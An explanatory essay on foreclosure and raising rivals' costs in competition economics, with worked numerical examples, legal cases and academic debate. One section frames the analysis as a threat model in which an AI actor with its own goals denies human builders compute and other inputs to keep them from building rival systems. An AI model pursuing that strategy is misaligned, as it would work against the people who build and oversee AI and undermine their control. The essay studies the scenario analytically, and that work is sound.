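# Denying Newcomers Essential Inputs: Foreclosure, Raising Rivals' Costs, and AI Systems That Could Restrict Human Builders

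## How control of an input can keep newcomers out

In economics and competition law, foreclosure means keeping a rival out of a market, or holding it back, by controlling an input the rival needs. A firm can refuse to supply the input, or supply it on terms so poor that the rival cannot compete. Economists have worked out when a firm gains from doing this, and courts have judged such conduct for more than a century.

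An invented town can illustrate the ideas. It has a single quarry, and people build their houses of stone. The quarry's owner sells stone to road-makers and wall-builders, and for years he has also run the only crew that builds houses. Then a mason moves to the town, rents a yard and asks to buy stone so that she can build houses too. The owner has to decide whether to sell it to her.

Suppose a house sells for $200,000. Labour, timber and land cost any competent builder $120,000, so no builder can afford to pay more than $80,000 for the stone in one house. Cutting that stone costs the owner $30,000, and he charges his other customers $50,000 for the same quantity. If the mason could buy at that price, she would earn $30,000 a house.

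### The vocabulary

The owner is the incumbent, the firm that already holds a strong position. The mason is the entrant, a newcomer who would compete with him if she could start up. Stone is an input, which is anything a producer needs to make a product. Inputs need not be physical. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), which deal with exclusion by dominant firms, also count services, networks, intellectual property and data as inputs.

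Quarrying is the upstream business, and building, which is closer to the final buyer, is the downstream one. The owner does both, so his business is vertically integrated. Firms often become vertically integrated by merging. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives the common example of an input manufacturer that merges with one of its customers. The FTC looks at whether the merged firm could cut off rivals' access to the input or make it more expensive.

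The labels "upstream" and "downstream" can be imprecise. Krattenmaker and Salop (1986) point out in *Anticompetitive Exclusion* that a firm that seems to be a customer can also be a supplier. If one estate agent handles every house sale in the town, builders pass their houses to the agent but also depend on the agent for a selling service. An incumbent with exclusive control of that service could keep the mason out as effectively as one with exclusive control of the stone.

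Stone is an essential input, or bottleneck, if the mason needs it and cannot replace or duplicate it at a cost that leaves building worthwhile. If bricks from the next valley cost her $75,000 a house, she would still make a $5,000 profit, so stone would be valuable to her but not essential. If the bricks cost $95,000, she would lose $15,000 on every house, so stone would be essential.

Economists and lawyers draw this line in different places. *A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) defines an input as essential if users who are denied it cannot duplicate it cheaply. The European Commission applies a stricter standard when a firm developed an input solely for its own use and then refuses to share it. The input must have no real or potential substitute, and even an inferior one will normally defeat the claim. If the owner opened his pit only to supply his own crew, the availability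 of bricks at $75,000 would probably let him refuse, even though buying them would take away most of the mason's profit. His position is weaker if he also opened it to serve other buyers, because the Commission holds that restricting access to an input can be abusive even when the input is not indispensable.

Foreclosure is complete if the owner turns the mason away. It is also complete if he quotes her $90,000, since no builder can pay more than $80,000. Rey and Tirole call such an extravagant price a "constructive refusal". Foreclosure can also be partial. The owner might favour one builder over the others, cut his blocks to a size that only his own crew's hoists can lift, or leave the mason's letters unanswered until the building season is over. Rey and Tirole also use "foreclosure" for a firm that sells its bottleneck good directly to the public and bundles it with another good, but the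 mason faces vertical foreclosure, in which the bottleneck good is an input to her own product.

Raising rivals' costs is a broader idea that covers anything a firm profits from doing because it makes its competitors' production more expensive, whether or not they leave the market. Suppose the owner charges the mason $70,000 for stone. She can stay in business, earning $10,000 a house, but she loses money on any house she sells for less than $190,000. At the ordinary price of stone, she could have gone down to $170,000. The owner can now keep the price of his own houses near $190,000 even though she is still competing with him.

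The owner can also raise the mason's costs without restricting her supply of stone. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) includes lobbying for regulations that a large firm can meet cheaply and its competitors cannot. Suppose the owner persuades the council to require every building firm to employ an engineer at $60,000 a year. He builds twenty houses a year, so the rule costs him $3,000 a house. The mason builds two, so it costs her $30,000 a house, which is her entire profit even when she buys stone at the ordinary price.

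Entry deterrence is action taken before a newcomer arrives, so that entry no longer pays. The owner might announce that he will never sell stone to another builder. He might also buy the only other hillside with good stone. This would be pre-emption, which means acquiring or tying up a scarce input before an entrant can obtain it. Successful deterrence is hard to observe, because a town with one builder looks the same whether he frightened the others off or the trade was never worth entering. The European Commission notes that the EU courts have treated obstacles that stop competitors from entering a market as a possible abuse in their own right.

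An entrant can bypass a controlled input by using a substitute, buying from another supplier or producing the input herself. A mason who can't get stone from the local quarry, for example, can build with brick, cart stone in from another district or open her own pit. Every claim that someone controls a bottleneck is partly a claim that bypass is too expensive or too slow.

### What input denial is not

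A newcomer can fail even if no one denies her anything. Suppose the owner's crew finds a faster way of building, so that labour, timber and land cost him $80,000 a house instead of $120,000, and he cuts his price to $145,000. The mason cannot match that price, because her houses would cost $150,000 even if he sold her stone at the cost of cutting it. She loses because he builds more cheaply, and buyers gain. The European Commission calls this competition on the merits, and says that the law does not prevent less efficient competitors from leaving the market as a result.

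The usual benchmark is therefore a hypothetical competitor as efficient as the incumbent but without its dominant position. Entrants find this benchmark hard to meet because they have seldom had time to become efficient. A mason building her second house is slower than a crew building its two-hundredth, and she may need access to stone to catch up. The European Commission observes that the courts have relied on the benchmark mostly in disputes about prices.

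Predatory pricing is the tactic most often confused with input denial. Here the owner sells stone to the mason at the ordinary $50,000, but undercuts her by selling his houses for $140,000 when they cost him $150,000. He plans to accept the loss until she gives up, then raise his price and recover the money. On twenty houses a year, he loses $200,000. The mason, matching his price on two houses that cost her $170,000 each, loses $60,000. Krattenmaker and Salop stress in *Exclusion and Antitrust* that the dominant firm loses money faster than its smaller victims do, in pursuit of an uncertain later gain.

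Raising the price of the rival's input avoids much of that risk. Salop and Scheffman argue that this strategy can be profitable immediately, because a rival with higher costs has reason to cut output and raise prices. The incumbent does not have to wait for the rival to leave, and it generally does not need large reserves to fund a price war. These claims are about what can happen under the right market conditions, and whether the owner of this quarry would gain depends on his other sales.

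The two tactics can be hard to tell apart when one firm sets both prices. Suppose the owner keeps stone at $50,000 and cuts the price of his houses to $165,000, which on its own looks like a bargain for buyers. He still makes a $15,000 profit on each one. The mason pays $170,000 to build a house and loses $5,000 on it, even though she builds as well as he does. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze, and the European Commission treats it separately from predatory pricing because the harm comes from the combination of the two prices.

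Ordinary scarcity differs from foreclosure because it also affects the firm that controls the input. If a flood closes half the pit, stone rises to $75,000 for everybody, and the owner's crew stands idle along with the mason's. Krattenmaker and Salop define foreclosure as conduct that restricts the supply of a key input to rivals without similarly restricting what is available to the firm behind it. If the owner kept his own crew fully supplied through the flood and sent the mason nothing, the flood would explain why stone was short but not why only the mason went without.

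It is harder to judge a firm that buys all the stone because it needs it. Suppose now that the quarry's owner builds nothing, and a large builder with a contract for a new hospital buys the whole year's output of a thousand loads and uses it all. The mason gets no stone. But any purchase keeps goods from other buyers, and in 1986 Krattenmaker and Salop knew of no court that had condemned a purchase for that reason alone when the buyer used everything it bought.

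If the builder uses six hundred loads and leaves four hundred in a field, he has taken more stone out of the market than his work required, which Krattenmaker and Salop call overbuying. If he instead takes no stone and pays the quarry not to sell to the mason, he has bought what they call a "naked" exclusionary right, and his only apparent purpose is to exclude her. A sensible test is whether he would have bought the same amount if she had never come to town. The test is hard to apply because he can say the four hundred loads are for next year's work, and he may be telling the truth. Even if nobody meant to exclude the mason, she is still short of the stone she needs to build her house.

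### What decides the outcome

Some people who worry about advanced AI argue that an AI actor would want to stop humans from building rival systems, and would do so by denying them inputs because that would take the fewest resources. An AI actor here means an AI system, or an organisation run by AI systems, that pursues its own goals and controls its own resources. Human builders depend on a few expensive inputs, above all compute (the processing capacity, mainly specialised chips in data centres, used to train and run AI models), so in this argument the AI actor is like the quarry owner and the human builder is like the mason.

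In a town or in an industry, the outcome turns on three questions.

To control an input, the incumbent has to hold or tie up enough of the supply that what remains is too little or too expensive for the entrant. Owning the only quarry is not enough if brick is nearly as good as stone, or if a farmer on the edge of town has stone under his field.

An owner who withholds stone loses the sales, so he has to weigh that loss against what he gains on houses. Making a rival's input more expensive and refusing to supply it are profitable under different conditions. Krattenmaker and Salop proposed that courts ask first whether the conduct unavoidably and significantly raises competitors' costs, and then whether those higher costs let the excluding firm raise its own price. They believed this kind of exclusion is real and harmful, but expected few claims to pass both steps.

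An excluded rival can try to find an equally good substitute or pay suppliers not to exclude it. In *Exclusion and Antitrust*, Krattenmaker and Salop argue that critics overstate both defences, because a good substitute may not exist and paying a supplier also raises the rival's costs. The effect of exclusion also depends on how long a substitute takes to develop. If the mason needs six months to open a pit, the delay is a nuisance, but if she needs ten years, the pit is of no practical use to her unless she has backers willing to wait.

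## When making a rival's inputs dearer pays

When the quarry owner charges the mason $70,000 for stone, she stays in business but can no longer undercut him by much. Whether he gains depends on how much this raises house prices and how much the tactic costs him. Salop and Scheffman (1983) stated this comparison as a general condition in *Raising Rivals' Costs*.

Their model has one dominant firm and a group of small rivals, which economists call a competitive fringe. No single rival can move the market price, so each takes it as given and produces until another unit would cost more than it would sell for. At any price, the dominant firm can sell the amount buyers want minus what the rivals supply, which is called its residual demand. It chooses the price that maximizes its profit given that demand.

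### The condition for a gain

Suppose buyers purchase 100 − P units of a product when its price is P dollars, and the rivals together supply P − k units. The rivals produce only when the price is above k, so more expensive inputs raise k. Each unit costs the dominant firm $20 to make.

When k is 20, the dominant firm's residual demand is (100 − P) − (P − 20), or 120 − 2P. Its profit is (P − 20) × (120 − 2P), which is highest at a price of $40. At that price, the firm sells 40 units and earns $800, while the rivals sell 20 units.

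Now suppose the rivals' inputs become more expensive and k rises to 40. Residual demand is then 140 − 2P, and the dominant firm's best price is $45. It sells 50 units and earns $1,250, while the rivals' sales fall to 5 units.

The dominant firm gains because its rivals now supply 20 fewer units at any given price. Each $1 increase in the price closes two units of that gap, because buyers take one unit less and the rivals make one more. If the dominant firm kept selling its usual 40 units, the price would therefore rise by $10, from $40 to $50, and its profit would rise to $1,200. It earns another $50 by charging $45 instead and selling ten more units.

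Such measures often raise the dominant firm's own costs too. Under Salop and Scheffman's condition, the firm gains if the price it can get for its current output rises by more than its average cost. The threshold in this market is therefore $10 a unit.

| | Price | Dominant firm's sales | Rivals' sales | Dominant firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $40 | 40 | 20 | $800 |
| Rivals' costs up $20 | $45 | 50 | 5 | $1,250 |
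| The same, own cost up $5 | $47.50 | 45 | 7.5 | $1,012.50 |
| The same, own cost up $10 | $50 | 40 | 10 | $800 |
| The same, own cost up $12 | $51 | 38 | 11 | $722 |

Two decades later, Scheffman returned to the theory with Higgins in *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs*. They point out that a firm that fails the condition at its current output may still gain at some other output. Supply and demand are linear here, so the $10 line is exact.

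How much of an increase in its own costs the dominant firm can absorb depends on how buyers respond to a higher price. If they did not cut their purchases at all, only the rivals' extra output could close the gap, and the price would have to rise by the full $20. The firm could then absorb a much larger increase. If buyers could switch to something just as good at $40, the price would not rise and the firm could not profit from raising its rivals' costs.

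Salop and Scheffman show in their later paper that, outside simple examples, the market price can fall. This can happen when the measure makes the rivals' output more responsive to price, because the dominant firm then loses more sales whenever it charges more. The rivals' profits can also rise. If a measure adds a lot to the cost of the last units they make and little to the cost of the rest, the price rises with the cost of those last units, and the rivals receive the higher price on everything they sell. Salop and Scheffman accept that conduct that benefits rivals in this way looks more like collusion than an attack.

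### Compared with a price war

Salop and Scheffman thought raising rivals' costs was more credible than predatory pricing, meaning that rivals have better reason to believe a firm will go through with it. In the same market, the dominant firm would have to charge $20, its own cost per unit, to stop its rivals producing by price alone. It would give up its whole $800 profit in every period it kept the price there. Once it raised the price again, the rivals would come back unless something prevented them, and because they know this, they can wait. When k rises from 20 to 40, by contrast, the dominant firm earns more from the first period on, so it has good reason to keep k high.

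Some cost-raising measures are also hard to undo. A firm can reverse a price cut overnight, but a mandatory product standard stays in force until somebody changes it.

A firm can also benefit without being dominant. If costs go up for nearly every grower of a crop, the market price rises, and a grower whose costs stayed the same earns more on each sack. A small firm could hardly raise its rivals' costs alone, but it might join others in asking a regulator to do it.

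All this concerns the firm's incentive. It also needs a way to raise its rivals' costs by a good deal more than its own.

### Overbuying and wage deals

A firm can raise the price of an input by buying more than it needs, like the hospital builder who left four hundred loads of stone in a field. The firm then pays the higher price too, an objection that Salop and Scheffman answer with the extreme case of a firm that has no use for the input.

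Suppose buyers again take 100 − P units. The rivals need one unit of a mineral for every unit they make, and their other costs rise as they expand. The mines yield 30 units of the mineral whatever its price. The dominant firm uses a different process that needs no mineral and costs $20 a unit. Without interference, the market price is $45. The rivals make 30 units, paying $15 per unit for the mineral, and the dominant firm sells 25 units and makes a profit of $625.

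The dominant firm now buys five units of the mineral, which it cannot use, and leaves them in a shed. The price rises to $20, so the purchase costs $100. The rivals make five units fewer, and the dominant firm sells five more at $45 each, which adds $125 to its profit and leaves it with a net gain of $25. Buyers still pay $45, because the dominant firm has replaced what its rivals no longer make.

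Real cases are harder to judge because the firm usually does use the input. Salop and Scheffman suggest comparing the price of the last unit the firm bought with the value of what the firm made from it. If the price was higher, the firm presumably bought the unit for some other reason. They also considered a stricter standard, under which a firm overbuys whenever it buys more than a large buyer that ignored the effect on its rivals would. But a large buyer normally buys less to keep the input's price down, so buying more than such a buyer would can do good as well as harm.

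Scheffman ran into the problem of proof at the start of his work on the theory, which, as he and Higgins recount, began at the FTC in a case against the largest American oil companies. The claim was that they were overbuying crude oil, which raised the wholesale price of petrol and squeezed the independent companies that sold it. The FTC asked him whether any economic theory could support this. He found one, but the facts did not fit it. The independents were gaining market share, in large part because the big companies were selling them more and more of their own surplus. The big companies' documents were full of worry about the independents and contained hints that they wanted to foreclose them, but Scheffman concluded that a squeeze made little sense when the big companies' supplies were helping the independents grow.

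A firm is in a better position to raise an input's price if it makes some of that input itself. In the first market, the rivals' extra $20 could come from an input that the dominant firm uses in the same quantity. If the dominant firm buys all it needs of that input, its own costs also rise by $20 and it loses. If it makes 60% of what it needs, its costs rise by only $8, which is under the $10 line. It must still pay for any extra purchases that drove the price up, which reduces its gain.

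A firm can also raise its rivals' costs through wages, without buying more of any input. *Wage Rates as a Barrier to Entry* (Williamson, 1968) examined the Pennington case, an American antitrust dispute in which a large soft-coal producer allegedly induced the union to drive up wages. As Salop and Scheffman summarise Williamson's analysis, an industry-wide wage contract raised costs more for the small firms, which relied on labour, than for the dominant firms, which relied more on machinery.

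Suppose a small mine needs four hours of labour for each ton of coal and a mechanised mine needs one. A $5 rise in the hourly wage adds $20 a ton to the small mine's costs and $5 to the mechanised mine's. In the market above, these cost increases would raise the dominant firm's profit from $800 to $1,012.50. This makes the allegation plausible but does not prove it, because a union has its own reasons to ask for higher pay, and a mechanised firm can benefit from a wage rise it did nothing to cause.

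### Costs that do not depend on output

The costs discussed so far rise with every unit a firm makes. Others are fixed however much it makes, such as a licence fee, the legal bill for a lawsuit, or the salary of the engineer the town council required every builder to employ. Economists have usually given fixed costs less attention because they do not change the cost of making one more unit, and so do not change the price or output of a firm that stays in the market. Krattenmaker and Salop therefore advised looking mainly at whether conduct raises the cost of additional output, although they noted that the distinction is less clear for a firm still deciding whether to enter.

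Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, argue that this leaves out a large part of the problem. A higher fixed cost can keep a rival out of the market or make it leave, and a firm may gain from imposing one even if it pays as much as the rival or more.

Suppose two equal firms each choose how much to make, with demand of 100 − P and a unit cost of $10. Each makes 30 units, the price is $40, and each earns $900. Either firm alone would make 45 units, charge $55 and earn $2,025. If one of them obtains a rule that costs each firm $900 a period, the rival's profit falls to zero and it leaves. The remaining firm earns $1,125 after paying the $900, which is more than it earned before. It would still gain if the rule cost it $1,100 and the rival $900. Conduct that raises the cost of each unit is seldom profitable when it raises the firm's own costs as much as its rival's. In the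 first market, the dominant firm was worse off if its own costs rose by more than half as much as its rivals'.

The rule might not need to cost $900. If the rival expects the other firm to make 45 units whatever happens, it can earn at most about $506, so a fixed cost slightly above that is enough to drive it out. Hviid and Olczak think the rival should expect this, because a firm is unlikely to seek a rule that hurts it unless it plans to have the market to itself. That is a demanding inference, and if the rival instead believes that the rule's sponsor will give up first, it stays. The two firms might also both stay and compete less hard to cover their costs. Hviid and Olczak cite a laboratory experiment in which sellers with large fixed costs used price signals to try to achieve this.

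In their model, a firm can also drive out a rival that produces more cheaply, as long as the cost difference is not too large. But the tactic works only with costs that the rival can avoid by leaving the market. Once an established rival has paid for its licence, the price of that licence gives it no reason to leave. A newcomer has not yet paid for anything, so it can avoid all these costs by staying out.

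### Exclusive contracts and the two-step test

An exclusive contract can deny rivals a supplier without raising the price they pay for the input. Suppose a builder who uses 200 loads of stone a year signs an exclusive contract with a quarry that produces 200 loads. The other builders can no longer buy there, and American courts once condemned such contracts for roughly that reason. Critics replied that the builder also stops buying his 200 loads from the remaining quarries, so the others have less stone available but also less competition for it, and the price need not change. Krattenmaker and Salop thought the critics were often right, and set out to identify the cases in which they were wrong.

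Suppose a district has five quarries with different owners, and one large builder wants to raise the price of stone for every other builder. Krattenmaker and Salop describe four methods. In the one they call Bottleneck, two of the quarries cut stone much more cheaply than the rest, and the builder pays those two not to supply his competitors, who have to turn to the more expensive ones. In Real Foreclosure, the quarries are all alike, and he keeps enough stone from his competitors to drive up the price of what remains, either by buying more than he needs or by paying suppliers not to sell, as the aluminium maker Alcoa reportedly did with electricity.

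He can also weaken competition among the quarries in two ways. In the strategy called Cartel Ringmaster, he gets all five to agree to charge other builders more, and he enforces the agreement. In the one called Frankenstein Monster, he signs exclusive contracts with three of the five, which leaves other builders with only two sellers. Those two have agreed to nothing, but they may now find it easy to raise their prices together.

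Liebeler's *Exclusion and Efficiency* describes a real ringmaster, Standard Oil, in the oil trade of the late 1870s. Three railroads carrying petroleum products out of western Pennsylvania agreed to fix their rates and share the traffic, and Standard was the only shipper big enough to enforce the agreement. Whenever one railroad took more than its share by secretly cutting its price, Standard moved its oil to the other two until the shares were back in line. In return, the railroads paid Standard a rebate on its own shipments and on its competitors'.

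Krattenmaker and Salop's test is first whether a contract significantly raises rivals' costs, and then whether it gives the firm power over price. A rise from $10 to $10.01 in the price of a key input would fail the first step. So would a rise from $1 to $2 in the price of one input if the others cost $1,000. As an example that fails both steps, they imagine one of twenty-five makers of wooden matches persuading two paper clip suppliers not to serve a competitor. The competitor could buy clips elsewhere or use staples. Even if its costs rose, competition from the other twenty-three makers and from paper matches would keep the price down.

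The second step is met only if the excluding firm faces no competitive pressure from any other source. Rivals that escaped the cost increase may be unable to expand, or may be so few that they prefer to raise prices along with the excluding firm. Newcomers must also be unable to make up the lost output, perhaps because the same contracts have raised their costs.

This step measures harm to buyers, which can differ from gain to the firm. In the first market, suppose an outside producer will supply any quantity at $40. The dominant firm can then no longer charge $45 when k rises to 40. But at $40 its rivals now supply nothing, so it can sell all 60 units that buyers want and earn $1,200 instead of $800. A firm that already earns $20 on every unit therefore has a reason to raise its rivals' costs even without gaining power over price, because it takes over their sales. Krattenmaker and Salop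 expected firms to have little reason to do this. An antitrust court might reasonably leave such a firm alone, even though its rivals would be just as thoroughly excluded.

### Whether rivals can outbid the excluder

The excluded firms can fight back. In *Turning Back the Antitrust Clock*, a 1990 critique in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*, Boudreaux thinks the theory deals with this badly. He uses Krattenmaker and Salop's example of suppliers who sell an input at its cost, $200. A firm offers them $50 for each unit they cut from their sales to a rival. Selling to the rival now means giving up the $50, so the suppliers charge the rival $250.

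Boudreaux doubts that the rival would do nothing. Suppliers profit from a bidding war, so they have reason to tell their other customers what the first firm is doing. The rival can offer $51 for a promise not to sell to the first firm, which then offers $52, and so on. The winner ends up paying the suppliers all the profit it would have made from winning, so only the suppliers are richer.

Krattenmaker and Salop reply that the two sides have unequal amounts at stake, which is true in the first market. When k rises from 20 to 40, the dominant firm gains $450 and its rivals together lose $187.50, so the rivals cannot match what it would pay. Buyers lose another $287.50 through the higher price and the purchases they give up. The rivals' and buyers' combined loss of $475 would be enough to outbid the dominant firm, but buyers are numerous and unorganised, and each would rather let someone else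 contribute.

Boudreaux objects that this comparison starts from a monopoly that already exists. The excluding firm first has to create one, by signing up several suppliers while several equally efficient competitors bid for the same contracts. This argument is strong when the competitors are as large as the excluding firm. It is weaker when they are a fringe of small firms, because none of them could use the whole supply as the dominant firm could, and each would pay only to protect its own small share of the $187.50. Even when equals bid, one firm may win all the contracts. Boudreaux allows for this and argues that the winner would earn only normal profits, but buyers would still face a monopolist.

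Krattenmaker and Salop argue that paying suppliers also raises rivals' costs. Boudreaux answers that the excluding firm has to pay as well, and that nobody has explained how it avoids doing so. He is right if everyone pays the same amount. In the first market, an extra $20 a unit for everybody would leave the dominant firm worse off. But the firm gains as long as it pays less than half of what its rivals pay, which it might manage by making part of the input itself or by holding an older contract at a fixed price.

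### Property rights and the shortage of proven cases

Liebeler, writing in the same magazine three years before Boudreaux, objected that the purpose of property is to raise other people's costs. An orange grower who puts up a fence makes oranges more expensive for a neighbour who used to take them for free. Ford cannot use a General Motors plant without paying for permission. If a court rules against the owner in such a dispute, it raises the owner's costs instead. Liebeler therefore thought the useful question was which rivals' costs the law should raise, and that Krattenmaker and Salop had no way to answer it.

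They would reply that their second step rules out most fences, since a firm must also gain the power to charge more than the competitive price. Liebeler considered this test unworkable because courts cannot tell what the competitive price is, and because that price depends on the property rights in dispute. The difficulty is smaller when a contract cuts off an existing supply, because a court can compare prices before and after. It is much greater when the firm created the input, as in Liebeler's example of an airline's computerised reservation system. Smaller airlines would have lower costs if they could use the system for free, but there is no earlier price to compare against, and free access would have weakened the reason to build it.

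He also argued that ordinary law already covered the real cases. When a buyer organises its suppliers against its rivals, the wrong is collusion among the suppliers, which courts had long condemned. A later case gives him some support. JTC, a company that wanted to bid for road-sealing work, could not buy the asphalt product it needed. Scheffman, who had been JTC's expert witness, and Higgins report that the suppliers refused even when JTC offered cash, and that they charged the established road-sealing firms 3 to 18 percent more than similar firms paid in a neighbouring region. An appeals court held that a jury could infer that the established firms had formed a cartel and were paying the suppliers to shut JTC out. The case fits the economics of raising rivals' costs, but the legal claim was conspiracy. The remaining defendants then settled.

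Scheffman and Higgins consider the theory logically sound, and they still rate cost-raising as a bigger worry than predatory pricing when a firm is dominant. But they think the theory offers little help in telling exclusion from ordinary competition, which also injures rivals, and they warn of many false alarms. Krattenmaker and Salop had reinterpreted a series of old antitrust cases as examples of raising rivals' costs, and Scheffman and Higgins judge most of those interpretations unproved. They make an exception for a detailed study of Standard Oil by Elizabeth Granitz and Benjamin Klein, which had so far survived scrutiny. Granitz and Klein themselves did not think their study supported condemning a contract between buyer and supplier unless competitors had also conspired. Frank Easterbrook, one of the judges who heard JTC's appeal, recommended leaving the theory "to the academy" for the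 foreseeable future.

Scheffman and Higgins believe the strongest cases involve firms that use governments, courts or patents against competitors, and they wanted the authorities to pursue more of them. They found few convincing examples outside that area, which they call striking because firms that lose access to an input tend to notice and complain loudly. This argument is persuasive for rivals already in business but less so for newcomers, because someone who sees the price of an input and decides not to start a company has no lost sales to show a court and may never learn why the input was so expensive.

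## When refusing to supply an essential input pays

An owner who refuses to supply an input to a rival loses all its sales to that rival, whereas charging the rival a higher price would still earn something on every unit sold. From the 1950s, economists and lawyers associated with the University of Chicago argued that refusing to supply is rarely profitable, because the owner of an essential input can already take all the available profit through its price.

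### The one-monopoly-profit argument

Suppose the town's quarry is also the only source of stone for paving slabs. Buyers purchase 100 − P slabs when a slab costs P dollars. Each slab takes one block of stone, which costs the owner $20 to quarry, and any competent mason can cut a block into a slab for $10. If the owner cuts all the slabs himself, his most profitable price is $65. He sells 35 slabs and makes a profit of $1,225.

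He can earn the same without cutting any slabs. If he sells blocks at $55 to every mason who asks, competition among them keeps the price of slabs at $65. Buyers again take 35 slabs, and he makes $35 on each block, so driving the masons out would gain him nothing.

*Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (Whinston 1989) quotes a version of this argument from the legal scholar Richard Posner. A customer will pay $1 for a computation that needs one second of computer time and ten punched cards, which anyone can buy for a cent each. A firm with a monopoly on computers can charge 90 cents for the second and let the customer buy the cards elsewhere. If it makes him buy the cards from it at ten cents each, they take up the full $1, so it has to give the computer time away.

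Refusal looks even worse if the newcomer can do the job for less. Suppose a mason arrives with a new saw and can cut a slab for $6. A slab now costs $26 in all, so the most profitable price is $63, at which buyers take 37 slabs and the total profit is $1,369. The owner can collect all of it by closing his own cutting yard and offering her 37 blocks for $2,109, or $57 each, which leaves her nothing after paying for the cutting. She would probably hold out for part of the $144 gain over refusing her, but the owner is better off than if he refused as long as he keeps any of it. If he kept his price at $55, he would still earn $1,225, and she would keep the $4 she saves on each slab.

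Refusing this mason therefore costs the owner up to $144. This holds as long as the owner can limit total sales to the level he wants, can charge any price, has no competitor in stone, and will still own the only quarry next year. Later economists examined what happens when each condition fails.

### An owner who cannot limit his sales

Hart and Tirole (1990), in *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure*, questioned whether an owner with several customers can limit his sales to the most profitable amount. Suppose the owner has no cutting yard and supplies two masons, Ann and Ben, who both cut slabs for $10 a slab. He would like to sell each of them 17.5 blocks at $55 a block.

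Once Ben has agreed, the owner and Ann can gain at his expense. If Ann secretly takes 26.25 blocks instead of 17.5, their joint profit rises from $612.50 to about $689. But the extra slabs push the price down from $65 to $56.25, and Ben, whose slabs cost him $65 each, loses $8.75 on every one. Ben can foresee this, so he will not pay $55, and neither will Ann.

In the outcome Hart and Tirole consider most plausible, each mason buys 23⅓ blocks, slabs sell for $53.33, and the owner earns $1,089 instead of $1,225. With ten masons he would earn only $405. Rey and Tirole conclude that an owner is keener to foreclose when the businesses he supplies compete harder. They compare him to a patent holder who cannot promise to stop selling licences, so nobody will pay much for the first one.

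The owner can solve the problem by merging with Ann and refusing to supply Ben. Every block he sold to Ben would now lower the price of his own slabs, so he doesn't want to sell him any. His refusal restores the $1,225 monopoly profit that he was failing to collect.

An exclusive contract with Ann might achieve the same thing, but Hart and Tirole explain why it can fail. Ann may be unable to check what leaves the quarry, the owner may sell to an outsider who resells to Ben, and a court may refuse to enforce the contract. Rey and Tirole add that the owner could build a reputation for restraint or work with a visibly small quarry. They also show that a law against charging customers different prices can help the owner. If he cannot offer Ann a secret discount, Ben has no reason to fear one and will pay the monopoly price.

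Laboratory evidence partly supports this theory. Rey and Tirole report an experiment in which Martin and colleagues had people play the supplier and two customers. Output stayed close to the monopoly level when the supplier made its offers publicly or had merged with a customer. When the offers were secret, output was often but not always higher.

The commitment problem gives the owner a weaker reason to refuse the mason with the new saw. Suppose he keeps his own cutting yard, sells her a batch of blocks and then decides how many slabs to cut himself. She will not pay $57 each for 37 blocks, because she expects him to cut slabs too and lower the price of slabs. His best plan is to sell her eight blocks at $55 each and cut 31 slabs himself, which earns him $1,241. He still prefers to supply her, but he earns only $16 more than he would by refusing.

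Refusal also makes little sense if the rival can easily bypass it. Suppose the owner has merged with Ann, and Ben can buy stone from a more expensive quarry at $31 a block. Ben will cut 16 slabs whether or not the owner supplies him. If the owner refuses, he earns $729 from his own slabs. If he sells Ben 16 blocks at just under $31, he earns another $176. Rey and Tirole find that an integrated owner in this position generally supplies its rival, at a price set by the cost of the alternative.

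The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2014) awarded Tirole that year's economics prize and credited him with successfully challenging the view that a firm could not profitably use vertical integration to extend a monopoly into another market. It said this challenge had made competition authorities more alert to the dangers.

### Price caps and other suppliers

An owner has a much simpler reason to withhold an input when he is not allowed to charge its full value. Suppose the town council caps the price of a block at $30 but not the price of slabs. If the owner sells blocks to the mason who has the new saw, she will sell slabs at just under $40, because above that price the owner would do better to cut them himself. Buyers take 60 slabs, and the owner earns $600 on the blocks. If he refuses to supply her, he can sell his own slabs at $65 and earn $1,225. In this market, refusal pays under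 any cap below $55.

A regulator that caps the price usually also orders the owner to supply. Rey and Tirole point out that the owner may then delay the connection to its network or provide a poor one. Some regulators instead let the owner charge no more than the price of the final good minus its own cost of processing. If slabs sell for $65 and the quarry owner spends $10 on cutting, he may charge $55, which leaves no profit for a mason with the same cutting cost. Rey and Tirole conclude that this rule often has little effect unless somebody also controls the final price.

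Refusal can pay even when another firm sells the same input. *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure* (Ordover, Saloner and Salop, 1990) makes this argument. Suppose the town has two quarries that each produce blocks at a cost of $20, and competition keeps the price at $20. Ann and Ben each earn $544 from slabs. One quarry merges with Ann and stops selling to Ben, so the other becomes his only supplier and raises its price to $37.50. Ben cuts his output by half, the price of slabs rises from $53.33 to $59.17, and Ann's business earns $851. Her quarry loses no profit by refusing Ben, because it was making none on stone.

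But the merged firm has a reason to go back on its refusal. It can offer Ben the same blocks for a cent less than $37.50 and take about $204 from the other quarry without affecting its own slab sales. The other quarry would then cut its price, and the two would soon be back at $20. Hart and Tirole object that models of this kind assume an integrated supplier can commit to not undercutting a rival supplier. The assumption is easier to accept if the firm has taken a step it cannot reverse, such as redesigning the input so it no longer fits its downstream rival's equipment.

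Rey and Tirole note that the argument also requires the remaining supplier to charge a simple price per unit. If the second quarry could charge Ben a fixed fee and then sell him blocks at $20, he would cut as many slabs as before, and their price would not rise. Rey and Tirole cite later models that drop the commitment assumption but still rely on simple prices.

A merger can also make inputs cheaper for the rival. *The Effects of Vertical Integration on Competing Input Suppliers* (McAfee 1999) models two suppliers that both charge above cost. After one of them merges with a customer, that customer gets its input at cost and buys less from the other supplier. The other supplier then lowers its price to everyone, and the merged firm responds by lowering its price to outsiders. In McAfee's simulations, the unmerged customer's costs fell by up to 8.5%. But he assumed that the two customers did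 not compete with each other, which removes the reason to foreclose. When they do compete, the incentive to foreclose can be stronger or weaker than this price-lowering effect.

### The recapture test

When a supplier wants to merge with one of its customers, analysts often ask whether the merged firm would profit by cutting off the customer's rivals. The firm would lose its margin on each unit of the input it refused to sell, but it would gain a sale whenever a buyer switched to it from a rival. Refusal pays if the share of the rival's lost sales that the firm recaptures, multiplied by its margin on each recaptured sale, is greater than the margin it loses on each unit of the input.

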